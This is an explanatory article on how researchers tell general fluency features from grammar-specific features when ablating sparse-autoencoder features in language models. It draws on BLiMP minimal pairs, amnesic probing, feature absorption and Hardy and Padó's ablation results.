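# Telling general fluency features from task-specific features in causal tests of language models

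## What are fluency features and task-specific features, and how are causal claims about them tested?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Interpretability researchers study how these networks produce their outputs, often by looking for features, which are directions or single units in a model's internal activity that each seem to carry one piece of information. To check what a feature does, they remove it while the model runs and measure what changes.

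Linguists call "The keys are on the table" and "\*The keys is on the table" a minimal pair because the sentences differ as little as possible and only one breaks a rule, here subject-verb agreement. The asterisk marks the ill-formed sentence. If a researcher finds a feature that is much more active on the ill-formed sentence, the feature may detect the agreement error. It may instead respond only to unlikely text, in which case it should also respond to a misspelling, a rare surname or a sudden change of topic. Both explanations fit the observation, and both predict that removing the feature will change how the model treats the ill-formed sentence.

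If the feature detects the error, it is a task-specific feature, and removing it changes the model's behaviour on the target phenomenon (whatever the feature is supposed to be about) but barely changes its behaviour on other text. If the feature responds to unlikely text, it is a general fluency feature, and removing it changes the likelihood the model assigns to text broadly, whether or not the target phenomenon is present.

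### From tokens to log-likelihood

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To score a whole sentence x, one takes the probability the model gave to each token that did come, takes the log, and adds up the results:

log P(x) = Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This sum is the sentence's log-likelihood, measured in nats if the logs are natural. Surprisal is the negative log-probability of a token or sentence, so high surprisal means low probability.

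For example, if a model gives "are" a probability of 0.2 and "is" a probability of 0.002 after "The keys", their surprisals are about 1.6 and 6.2 nats. The gap of 4.6 nats corresponds to a factor of 100 in probability. The words after the verb are the same in both sentences, but they can still widen or narrow the gap because the model predicts them from a different beginning. Each extra token adds another negative term to the sum of log probabilities, so long sentences tend to score lower than short ones, largely regardless of what they say.

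### What a feature is, and how researchers find one

The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which a stack of layers changes step by step before the model outputs probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this list as a shared channel, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds its output to. A researcher can therefore alter the list at one layer and let the remaining layers compute from the altered version.

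A single number in the list is often a poor unit of study because it may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers mostly look instead for directions, which are fixed combinations of the numbers. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a feature's activation must predict the presence of some concept, and the feature must be causally relevant to that concept. Researchers can check the prediction by observing the model as it runs, but they need an experiment to test causal relevance.

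A standard tool for finding features without deciding beforehand what to look for is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a separate network that learns to rewrite the model's activations h as a small number of active features from a large dictionary, and then to rebuild h from them. In the classic form, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z holds the feature activations and the decoder D turns them back into model activations. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises having much active at once, and λ sets the balance. Some newer designs simply keep the k largest entries of z and set the rest to zero.

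This objective does not refer to grammar or any other concept. A person or program adds the label "agreement error" later, after looking at which texts activate the feature. If all the texts with errors are also unlikely, the labeler cannot tell from them whether the feature detects errors or unlikely text.

### Reading out and intervening

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, use about the simplest probe possible. They average the activations over grammatical sentences, average them over ungrammatical ones, and take the difference. A new sentence counts as grammatical if its activations point along that difference. If a probe works on new sentences, the information is present in the activations,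 but the model may not use it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, measured how far apart presence and use can lie. They worked with BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. For each of six linguistic properties they trained linear classifiers, deleted the directions those classifiers relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier did more than about a point better than always guessing the commonest label. Then they let BERT predict words from what remained. As a control they deleted the same number of random directions. Four of the six properties, with all figures in percent:

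| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 59.25 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Named-entity type | 93.53 | 86.09 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.34 | 31.76 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 11.44 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |

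A probe can find the starts of phrases quite well, but BERT predicts words no worse without that information. These figures are for words that BERT could see. When the researchers hid the target word, as in BERT's training, the loss from removing phrase starts was still under one point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have used the information at an earlier layer, so the result applies only to one part of the network. Removing parts of speech causes a loss of 32 points, compared with fewer than 5 for random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses them. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing grammatical relations took out 738 directions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage.

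A later paper on the same method, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), lists what researchers should show before claiming that a model uses some information. The model must encode the information, removing it must make predictions worse, random removal must do less harm, and restoring the information must restore performance.

Ablation means removing a feature during the computation. To ablate an SAE feature, researchers set its activation to zero, or to a neutral value such as its average, before the decoder rebuilds the activations. In steering, they add a multiple of the feature's direction, so that h becomes h + αv, and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. The direction v can be a difference of averages, like the one Li and Kim use for reading. Barez and colleagues describe a refusal direction, which is the difference between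 a model's average activations on requests it refuses and on matched requests it answers. Intervening along this direction can strongly change how readily the model refuses.

Ablation and steering show that a direction affects the output, but it is harder to establish what the direction contributes. Barez and colleagues warn that one intervention may affect several features at once. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes "collateral damage" to the model's representations, which researchers can mistake for the effect of removing the target property. The same paper raises a worse problem. If removing property A and removing property B change the behaviour in the same way, researchers cannot tell from the experiment which property was responsible. The researcher in the keys example faces this problem, with "agreement error" as A and "unlikely text" as B.

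### Grammatical, acceptable, plausible, likely

Part of the trouble is that people conflate several notions of a "good" sentence. A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language. It is acceptable if speakers judge that it sounds right, which researchers measure by asking them. It is plausible if what it describes could well be true. It is likely under a model if that model gives it a high log-likelihood.

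These don't always go together. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no sense, and it was very unlikely text, at least when he coined it in 1957. "\*The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this slip when a plural noun stands just before the verb. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, consider it almost certainly more likely to occur than a correct but unusual sentence about a key too rusted to fit its keyhole. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat speakers' acceptability judgments as varying with both grammaticality and plausibility.

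Likelihood under a model is also a mixture, and a broader one. Li and Kim list word frequency, sentence length, plausibility and world knowledge among the things that affect it. When Hu and colleagues scored a few short strings with GPT-2, a model from 2019, the correct "The moons emerge" got a higher surprisal than the incorrect "\*The moon emerge". Their explanation is that people on Earth rarely mention more than one moon.

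In "general fluency feature", fluency means only likelihood under the model. Papers on steering also use the word for how well a model's generated text reads, usually as scored by another language model. The two measures can differ, because repetitive text can be very likely under the model and still read badly.

### BLiMP, the usual test material

Many things besides grammar affect the probability a model gives a sentence, so a test of grammar has to hold them constant. Hu and colleagues give an example that doesn't, which compares "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "\*He went to the store herself". A model may well give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability simply because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia". A minimal pair avoids this by comparing two sentences with almost the same message.

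The standard collection of such pairs for English is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues introduced in *BLiMP* (2019). It has 67 sets, or paradigms, of 1,000 pairs each. Each paradigm isolates one contrast, and the paradigms fall into 12 phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement (six paradigms) and the licensing of words like "ever". Some later work, including *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) and Hardy and Padó's *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026), counts 13 phenomena. The additional one in Hardy and Padó's list is s-selection, a verb's restrictions on the meaning of its subject or object.

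Linguists wrote templates, and a script generated the sentences by filling them from a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries annotated for grammar and meaning. The two sentences in a pair have the same length, counted in vocabulary entries, and differ in at most one entry. To check the labels, 20 people judged five pairs from each paradigm. The majority judgment matched the label 96.4% of the time, and individual judgments matched it 88.6% of the time.

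Generating sentences this way can produce odd meanings. Warstadt and colleagues say that implausible sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", turn up "occasionally". They argue that this does no harm because both sentences of the pair are then equally implausible, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar. According to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), the templates "often" produce implausible meanings and low structural diversity. BLiMP's own showcase examples, which include "There was bound to be a fish escaping" and a doctor who cleans one important book, tend to support this second assessment. Warstadt and colleagues' argument holds for comparisons within a pair, but it is less helpful for an experiment that looks at the well-formed sentences on their own. A correct but odd sentence is still unlikely text,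 and a feature for unlikely text may well be active on it.

### The control on well-formed sentences

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ran a removal test on BLiMP. For each paradigm, they picked the 1% of a model's units whose activity differed most between the good and the bad sentences. They set those units to zero and counted how often the model still gave the good sentence of a new pair the higher probability. Over seven models, accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% when they zeroed a random 1% of units. The drop from zeroing the selected units ranged from 0.76% in a DeepSeek model to 20.91% in a Gemma model.

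The random control zeroes the same number of units or features, chosen without regard to the target. It tests whether any damage of that size would have had the same effect, but it doesn't show whether the targeted features detect errors or respond to unlikely text in general. An error usually makes a sentence less likely, so a search that contrasts good and bad sentences can pick up either kind of feature, and zeroing features that carry information about likelihood for all text could also do more damage than zeroing random ones. Accuracy also doesn't show which sentence in the pair changed in score.

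Hardy and Padó measured the two sentences separately. They hypothesized that a violation detector lowers the log-likelihood of an ill-formed sentence, so removing it should raise the log-likelihood. They ran each sentence through the model three times with an SAE in place: once with all its features intact, once with the candidate features set to zero, and once with an equal number of random features set to zero. The intact run is the baseline, so that the SAE's reconstruction errors aren't mistaken for effects of removing features.

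Δbad is the change in log-likelihood that an ablation causes on the violating sentence, and Δgood is the change on its well-formed partner. Ablating a violation detector should produce a Δbad above zero and above the random control, and a Δgood close to zero. Ablating a general fluency feature changes both. One can also compare Δbad minus Δgood with the same quantity under the random control, which gives the difference in differences.

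Hardy and Padó check the well-formed sentences to rule out "non-specific fluency degradation", and in most of their tests the candidate features failed that check. "The keys are on the table" contains no agreement error, so removing a feature that only detects agreement errors should not change the sentence's log-likelihood. If the log-likelihood changes more than it would under random removal, the feature carries something that is also present in correct sentences. This reasoning does not depend on using SAEs or BLiMP.

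## Why do features found by contrasting good and bad sentences also carry likelihood?

An error usually makes a sentence less likely, so contrasting good and bad sentences can find features for either correctness or likelihood. How closely the two are related depends on how errors get into text, and Hu and colleagues give a simple mathematical model of this.

### How an error lowers a sentence's probability

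In this model a writer has a message m in mind and puts it into words, either following the grammar (G = 1) or making an error (G = 0). Any string s could come from several messages, with or without an error, so its probability is a sum over all the possibilities:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, G) · P(G | m) · P(m)

The sum runs over every message and both values of G. For simplicity, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as different messages. Writers make an error with a small probability ε, which is roughly the same for every message. There are K possible errors, all equally likely, and after one error writers make another, again with probability ε.

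Now take a minimal pair. The correct sentence appears when the writer has the message and makes no error:

P(good) ≈ P(m) · (1 − ε)

For the incorrect sentence, the writer has to make an error (ε), stop after one (1 − ε), and make this particular error out of the K possible ones (1/K):

P(bad) ≈ P(m) · ε(1 − ε) / K

Dividing the first by the second cancels P(m) and 1 − ε and leaves K/ε. In logs, the gap between the two sentences is log K − log ε, whatever the message is.

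If ε is 0.01 and K is 20, the correct sentence is 2,000 times as likely as the incorrect one, a gap of 7.6 nats. A second error would multiply the ratio by 2,000 again.

The gap in surprisal between the correct and incorrect sentences is the same for common and rare messages, but the surprisals themselves differ greatly. For a message with a probability of one in a million, the correct sentence has a surprisal of 13.8 nats and the incorrect one 21.4. For a message with a probability of one in ten billion, the figures are 23.0 and 30.6. So the correct sentence for the rare message is more surprising than the incorrect sentence for the common one. A feature that simply follows surprisal would be more active on the incorrect sentence within each pair, but more active on the correct sentence in this comparison across pairs.

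The message cancels only if both sentences have the same one, and real pairs only come close. This is why GPT-2 could assign a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to "\*The moon emerge". The incorrect string is one error away from "The moons emerge", but also from the far more common "The moon emerges". With the values of ε and K above, the incorrect string becomes the more likely one once the message about one moon is about 2,000 times as common as the message about several. Word frequency can have a similar effect. "Is" is more common than "are", which can favour "\*The keys is on the table". Li and Kim point out that even for controlled pairs, researchers don't really know how such factors combine with grammaticality to produce the measured differences in probability.

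### Testing the model on real pairs

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for English, and two smaller models from the same families for Chinese.

If the message contributes to the probability of both sentences in a pair, their log-likelihoods should be correlated, and less strongly when the sentences differ more in meaning. Hu and colleagues tested this on about 277,000 pairs, including nearly all of BLiMP. They sorted the pairs into ten equal groups by how far apart the two sentences were in meaning, as measured by a separate network. The correlation was strong and positive, and it generally weakened as the distance grew. Much of the variation in likelihood among ungrammatical sentences therefore has nothing to do with their errors.

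The second prediction is that the gap in log-likelihood should follow the gap in speakers' acceptability ratings, since the message cancels within a pair. Hu and colleagues took existing ratings for 1,883 English pairs from articles in a linguistics journal and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook, and dropped the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most. The two gaps correlated in both languages. In English the correlation weakened as the sentences in a pair grew further apart in meaning, again as predicted, but the Chinese data showed no clear pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest several reasons, including a narrower spread of distances in the Chinese set. That set is also very small for this purpose, with only about 16 pairs in each of ten groups.

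The last prediction is that probability will separate good sentences from bad ones poorly once they are no longer in pairs. The measure is the chance that a randomly drawn good sentence scores higher than a randomly drawn bad one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Hu and colleagues tried raw log-likelihood and four adjusted versions, which correct for factors such as sentence length and word frequency. None exceeded 0.75 on the pooled English data. Averaging over tokens worked better than the plain sum, as did a score that also subtracts each token's general frequency. When the sentences were paired, the models preferred the good one in about 80% of pairs, a figure on the same kind of scale. Pairing clearly helps, but not by a huge margin over the best adjusted score.

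### Is probability evidence of grammatical knowledge?

The poor separation matters to a dispute about whether probabilities can reveal grammatical knowledge at all. The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models. As Li and Kim summarise the reasoning, ungrammatical sentences are rare in the training text, and training maximises the likelihood of that text. A model that prefers the grammatical sentence may therefore be responding to either its grammaticality or its likelihood, and the same problem arises for a single feature. Katzir supported the argument with cases in which a model preferred a likely but ungrammatical continuation to a grammatical one. Katzir (2026) still lists "correctness vs. likelihood" as an architectural consideration in lecture slides on large language models.

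Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked models for grammaticality judgments and found that the answers were often wrong, changed between attempts and leaned towards "yes". Jennifer Hu and others re-evaluated the models in 2024 by comparing probabilities within minimal pairs, and concluded that the models agree with human judgments on key constructions. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this method applies different standards to people and models and so overestimates the models. People can judge a sentence without seeing its partner. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, also warn against such "double standards" and call claims of human-like grammar in models premature. They argue that if probability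 reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones.

Hu and colleagues reply that no such threshold can exist for raw probability. Suppose an ungrammatical string has a probability of one in a billion. Probabilities add up to one, so no more than a billion strings can be that likely or more. A language with no limit on sentence length has infinitely many grammatical sentences, so all but a finite number of them must be less likely than the ungrammatical string. Hu and colleagues also defend using a different test for models, because a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" could capture sentence structure just as well and still fail when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

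This reply is convincing when the complaint is about a threshold on raw probability. It answers the broader complaint less completely, because the argument about length doesn't apply to adjusted scores, and these still separated good sentences from bad ones poorly. Hu and colleagues' model predicts this poor separation, since messages vary so much in probability. But the critics are right that nobody has a simple function of probability that can judge a single sentence the way a speaker can.

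Neither side's evidence settles whether a model contains anything like G. In Hu and colleagues' framework, G describes how text comes about. A model that had learned sentence probabilities very well would prefer the good sentence in most pairs, whether or not it computed grammaticality separately. Hardy and Padó describe their search for violation detectors as a search for G inside the model. The best evidence that a model contains something like G comes from probes, such as those of Wang and colleagues, whose scores correlate only weakly with string probability.

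### The selection problem

The obvious way to find a detector for G among thousands of SAE features is to rank them by how much more active they are on bad sentences than on good ones, as Hardy and Padó's sensitivity score does. But most of the bad sentences are also less likely than their good partners. Hardy and Padó's models gave the good sentence the higher log-likelihood in 74 to 80% of pairs, and all 25 models that Li and Kim examined assigned good sentences a higher probability on average. Any feature whose activity rises with surprisal will therefore tend to score well.

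The following three features are invented, and for simplicity each has one activation per sentence. The first is active only when a sentence has a violation, the second follows surprisal, and the third is an equal mixture of the two. The good sentence has a surprisal of 30 nats and its ungrammatical partner has 37.5, a difference of 7.5 nats, which is roughly the gap calculated above. The last column is for a grammatical sentence with rare words and a surprisal of 45 nats.

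| Feature | Good sentence | Bad sentence | Score (bad minus good) | Correct but rare sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation only | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Surprisal only | 6.0 | 7.5 | +1.5 | 9.0 |
| Half of each | 3.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 | 4.5 |

All three features rank equally. Adding more pairs of the same kind would not change this, because violation and surprisal rise together in every such pair. The features differ only in the last column, and the ranking does not use sentences of that kind on their own.

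Controlling the pairs more tightly makes this problem worse. In an ideal minimal pair, both sentences carry the same message, so only the error can make one less likely than the other. This is useful for studying grammar through probability, but it means the pair cannot distinguish a feature for errors from a feature for low likelihood. Separating the two requires correct sentences that are surprising, or errors that are likely, such as the one in "\*The key to the cabinets are on the table". Hardy and Padó's models preferred the bad sentence in 20 to 26% of BLiMP pairs. These pairs contain likely errors, but an average over all pairs hides them.

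### What training rewards

A ranking that lets in both general and task-specific features does more harm when a model has many general ones, and the training objective gives reason to expect many. Training minimizes the total surprisal of the training text, without referring to grammar. A model learns grammatical distinctions only because they help it predict the next token, and it learns anything else that helps for the same reason. A feature that is useful after any unexpected word is useful far more often during training than one that is useful only after an agreement error.

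A model's reading order also affects which features the contrast can find. "The keys are on the table" and "\*The keys is on the table" both begin with "The keys". After these words, the model already gives "is" a low probability, perhaps because some feature represents the subject as plural. That feature has the same activation in both sentences, because the model has read the same words, so it scores zero. Features can differ only once the model has read "are" or "is". By then it has already assigned the verb's probability, so features that differ there can affect only its predictions for "on the table".

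So when paired sentences share their beginning, the ranking excludes the features that made the error unlikely and includes only those active once the error has occurred. Li and Kim's probe results are consistent with this. For 40 of BLiMP's 67 paradigms, annotations mark the word at which the sentence becomes ungrammatical. The probes detected no difference between good and bad sentences at the token before that word, but did detect one at the word itself and at the final punctuation mark.

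A model might plausibly use such features to adjust how confident its next predictions are. A writer who has made one slip may make another, and after any unexpected word it makes sense to spread probability over more possible next words. A feature that does this would be a general fluency feature. Researchers have found neurons that regulate a model's confidence on text in general.

Even if a model does represent agreement errors separately, that representation may overlap with others. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model can represent many more concepts than there are numbers in its activations by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Suppose the directions for agreement errors and surprisal have a cosine of 0.2. A correct sentence with a surprisal signal of 10 then has a component of 2 along the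 error direction. If a researcher removes everything along that direction, this component is removed too, which changes the model's representation of the correct sentence.

### Feature absorption

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to undo this overlap by giving each concept its own feature. Chanin and colleagues show that they fail systematically when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, but a "starts with S" feature can be inactive on "short" while remaining active on other words that start with S. This happens because training penalises activity, and the autoencoder can rebuild the same activations with less activity if the "short" feature writes both directions.

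Suppose the two directions are at right angles and that they, like every direction in the SAE's dictionary, have length 1. Two separate features with an activation of 1 each have a total penalty of 2λ. A single merged feature must represent the sum of the two directions, which has length √2, so its activation is √2 and its penalty is about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the merged version has the lower loss. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

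They first produced it in a toy setting with four artificial concepts. The SAE recovered all four when the concepts occurred independently. They then changed the data so that one concept occurred only alongside a second, more general one. The general concept's feature stopped responding whenever the specific concept was present, and the specific concept's feature represented both concepts.

Chanin and colleagues then found it in a real model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. One SAE has a feature, number 6510, that seems to detect words starting with S. It is active on most such words but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word, number 1085, is active instead. Feature 1085 points in the direction of the "starts with S" probe only about a fifth as much as feature 6510 does, but on "short" it is about five times as strong as feature 6510 would normally be, so it contributes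 about as much of the S information. When they ablated the active features one at a time, feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on whether the model named the correct first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from feature 1085, ablating what remained of it had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more frequent in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer features active at once, but choosing a different size or sparsity doesn't remove it. They think their count was too low because they counted a case only if the main features for a letter were completely inactive and one other feature clearly had the largest effect. They also relied on ablating features at the word itself, which stops working after layer 17 because the model has by then copied the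 letter information to a later position.

Later work addressed both limits. After manual inspection turned up patterns that the first measure missed, *SAEBench* (2025) introduced measures for partial absorption, where the main feature is still weakly active, and for cases where several features share the absorbed part. It also replaced ablation with a calculation of how much each feature contributes to the probe. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports that this makes the results more consistent across layers. However, the calculation shows only that the information is present, while ablation also showed that the model uses it.

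These measurements all concern first letters, but grammar has a similar structure because an agreement error nearly always makes text less likely. An SAE could therefore learn an agreement-error feature that represents both the error and the low likelihood of the text, while its general feature for unlikely text does not activate on those sentences. Ablating the agreement-error feature would remove both kinds of information.

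Hardy and Padó suggest absorption as one possible reason why their candidate features also affected well-formed sentences, but they did not test it. A feature that had absorbed "unlikely text" into "agreement error" would be active only on agreement errors, so ablating it should leave correct sentences alone. Absorption could still contribute indirectly if many narrow features each absorbed a bit of the violation signal, for particular words or constructions. None of them would then be active in enough pairs to rank highly. The highest-ranked features would instead be those that are active in nearly every sentence and a little more active in surprising ones, and ablating those would affect well-formed sentences too.

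## What happened when well-formed sentences were used as the control?

Hardy and Padó looked for features that respond to grammatical errors and found that removing them usually affected how models handled correct sentences too. Across six models and 13 grammatical phenomena, only one of the 78 combinations passed all three of their criteria with statistical significance. But in their detailed results for GPT-2, correct sentences share about a fifth of the effect for some phenomena and nearly all of it for others. Some of the failures also come from the scoring.

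### How they chose the features

The experiments used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion) and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (2 billion and 9 billion). For each model, they used published SAEs at four depths, after roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the layers. The GPT-2 and Qwen SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest features active. The Gemma SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, which learn their dictionary in nested parts and are trained so that a small part alone gives a usable reconstruction.

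They ranked the features at each layer with a sensitivity score:

Φⱼ = (1 / NT) Σᵢ Σₜ (zᵢₜⱼ,bad − zᵢₜⱼ,good)

Here z is the activation of feature j at token t of sentence pair i, N is the number of pairs and T is the number of tokens. The score is how much more active the feature is, on average, in the violating sentences. The k features with the highest scores became the candidates. Hardy and Padó set aside a fifth of BLiMP for testing and used the rest to tune settings such as k, which was 15 for the GPT-2 results below.

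The score depends on the difference in a feature's activation between the two sentences, but ablation removes the whole activation. Suppose one feature has an average activation of 0.4 on violating sentences and 0 on well-formed ones, while another has 50.5 and 50. Their scores are 0.4 and 0.5, so the second feature ranks higher. Setting it to zero also removes an average activation of 50 on the well-formed sentences, which almost certainly changes how the model processes them. Kryvosheieva and colleagues instead ranked units by a t-statistic, which divides the difference by a measure of how much the activations vary. This gives less weight to a small difference between large, variable activations, but it still ignores how active a unit is on well-formed sentences.

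For the random control, Hardy and Padó drew k other features from those with a non-zero score. This excludes features that are never active on BLiMP, which would make the control meaningless. They did not match the random features to the candidates by how often or how strongly they are active, so the candidates may have a larger effect just because there is more activation to remove. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used controls matched in this way for features involved in learning from examples in the prompt.

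### The three criteria

Δbad and Δgood have the same meaning as before, and L′ is a sentence's log-likelihood after the ablation. A real violation detector should meet all three of these criteria at the same layer:

- **F1, an effect on violations.** The mean of Δbad is above zero, and Δbad is significantly larger than under the random control.
- **F2, stability of well-formed sentences.** The mean of Δgood lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and Δgood does not differ significantly from the random control.
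- **F3, a stronger effect on violations.** The mean of L′(bad) − L′(good) is above zero, and significantly larger than under the random control.

A shift of 0.05 nats changes a sentence's probability by about 5%. Hardy and Padó would have preferred a limit of 0.01 nats, but allowed for the noise that any ablation introduces. The formula for F3 given here reverses the order of subtraction in their printed version, to match both their description of the criterion and their numbers.

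They tested significance with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two conditions by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance. Because they ran many tests, they lowered the p-value threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.00025.

### Few phenomena passed

The table gives the number of phenomena, out of 13, whose averages met each criterion on at least one of the four layers. The number in brackets is how many of those also passed the significance test.

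| Model | F1 | F2 | F3 | All three at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11 (9) | 6 (6) | 10 (5) | 2 (1) |
| Gemma 3, 270M | 13 (13) | 4 (0) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 13 (13) | 2 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 8 (8) | 4 (4) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 10 (10) | 1 (0) | 8 (4) | 1 (0) |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 6 (6) | 2 (1) | 9 (3) | 1 (0) |

Across all the models, F1 held in 61 of 78 cases, F3 in 30 and F2 in only 19. All three held together in four cases, and the result was significant in one of those. This way of counting favors the hypothesis, because each phenomenon had four layers at which it could pass.

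The high count for F1 shows that the ranking finds features that matter. Removing them usually raised the probability of violating sentences more than removing random features did. A study with a random control but no well-formed control could have reported violation detectors for most phenomena in most models.

Removing 15 features at once might affect well-formed sentences even if one of the 15 were a perfect detector, because the other 14 could cause the effect. Hardy and Padó therefore repeated the test with only the highest-ranked feature. F2 still mostly failed, though they give no figures. They conclude that the problem doesn't come only from combining features, and that single features carry both kinds of information. This is reasonable for the features they tested, but it doesn't follow for the rest of the dictionary, because they chose the single feature using the same score, which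 can rank a general feature first.

### How much of the effect is shared

Pass counts don't distinguish a feature that affects correct sentences slightly from one that affects them as much as incorrect ones. The GPT-2 results in the next table allow a finer comparison. The first three columns of numbers are Hardy and Padó's averages in nats, rounded, and the last two are computed from their unrounded figures. "Shared" is Δgood as a percentage of Δbad where both are positive, and the last column is the difference in differences.

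| Phenomenon | Δbad | Δgood | Δgood, random features | Shared | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler-gap dependencies (question words and their gaps) | +0.594 | +0.204 | +0.037 | 34% | +0.381 |
| Quantifiers ("every", "at least") | +0.439 | +0.129 | −0.050 | 29% | +0.312 |
| S-selection (what a verb's subject or object can mean) | +0.426 | +0.216 | +0.006 | 51% | +0.215 |
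| Determiner-noun agreement ("these dogs") | +0.185 | +0.046 | +0.018 | 25% | +0.132 |
| Control and raising ("bound to be") | +0.022 | −0.088 | −0.073 | n/a | +0.104 |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | +0.379 | +0.294 | +0.022 | 78% | +0.076 |
| NPI licensing ("ever") | +0.247 | +0.170 | +0.012 | 69% | +0.076 |
| Irregular forms ("broke", "broken") | +0.084 | +0.016 | +0.029 | 19% | +0.064 |
| Anaphor agreement ("herself") | −0.170 | −0.211 | −0.017 | n/a | +0.041 |
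| Subject-verb agreement | +0.263 | +0.229 | −0.022 | 87% | +0.033 |
| Binding (what "himself" can refer to) | +0.094 | +0.083 | +0.025 | 88% | +0.008 |
| Argument structure (which objects a verb takes) | −0.019 | −0.025 | +0.044 | n/a | +0.006 |
| Island effects (where question words cannot come from) | −0.796 | −0.735 | −0.012 | n/a | −0.052 |

For subject-verb agreement, the ablation made the violating sentences about 30% more probable and their correct partners about 26% more probable, so almost none of the effect was specific to agreement errors. For quantifiers, the violating sentences gained 0.439 nats and the correct ones gained 0.129, so more than two thirds of the effect depended on the violation. The results for filler-gap dependencies were similar to those for quantifiers.

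So the features mix general fluency with violation-specific effects to varying degrees. The difference in differences is positive in 12 of the 13 phenomena and above 0.1 in five of them. The features don't respond only to violations, but for quantifiers and filler-gap dependencies, part of their effect is tied to the violation. In the earlier worked example, an error lowered a sentence's log probability by 7.6 nats. That figure rests on invented error rates, but an effect of 0.38 nats would be only a small part of any penalty of roughly that size.

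Some of the sharing comes from the opening words that both sentences of a pair have in common. If a candidate feature is active on "The" in the keys example, removing it changes the model's prediction of "keys" by the same amount in both sentences. This is a real effect on correct text, so it rightly counts against the feature in F2. It cancels in Δbad minus Δgood, so that difference is a better measure of the features' effect on the error specifically.

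Ablating the features made well-formed sentences more likely in nine of the 13 phenomena, whereas an ablation that simply damaged the model's fluency would have made them less likely. This increase would be expected if the features lower the model's confidence after unlikely text, because many of BLiMP's correct sentences are odd enough to activate them. The same features may well improve prediction on ordinary text, but this is a guess because the experiment didn't include any.

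For island effects, anaphor agreement and argument structure, the ablation had the opposite effect to what the hypothesis predicts. The candidate features were more active on violating sentences, but removing them made those sentences less likely, so the features were helping the model to predict them. For island violations, the average drop was 0.80 nats, which corresponds to losing more than half of the sentence's probability.

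### F3 depends on where the model started

Hardy and Padó describe F3 as a check that the ablation affects violating sentences more than well-formed ones. Their formula measures something else, namely which of the two sentences the ablated model prefers. The two are related as follows:

L′(bad) − L′(good) = [L(bad) − L(good)] + (Δbad − Δgood)

The bracket on the right is the preference before any ablation. Only the last part comes from removing the features, and it can be much smaller than the bracket. NPI licensing passes F3 with a value of +3.90, but 3.82 of that was there before the ablation, which added only 0.08. For island effects, the ablation moved the preference by 0.06 in the wrong direction, but the phenomenon still passes because the starting value of 0.07 left a total of +0.004. Determiner-noun agreement has the fourth-largest effect in the table above but fails, because its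 preference started at −0.66 and the ablation raised it by only 0.14.

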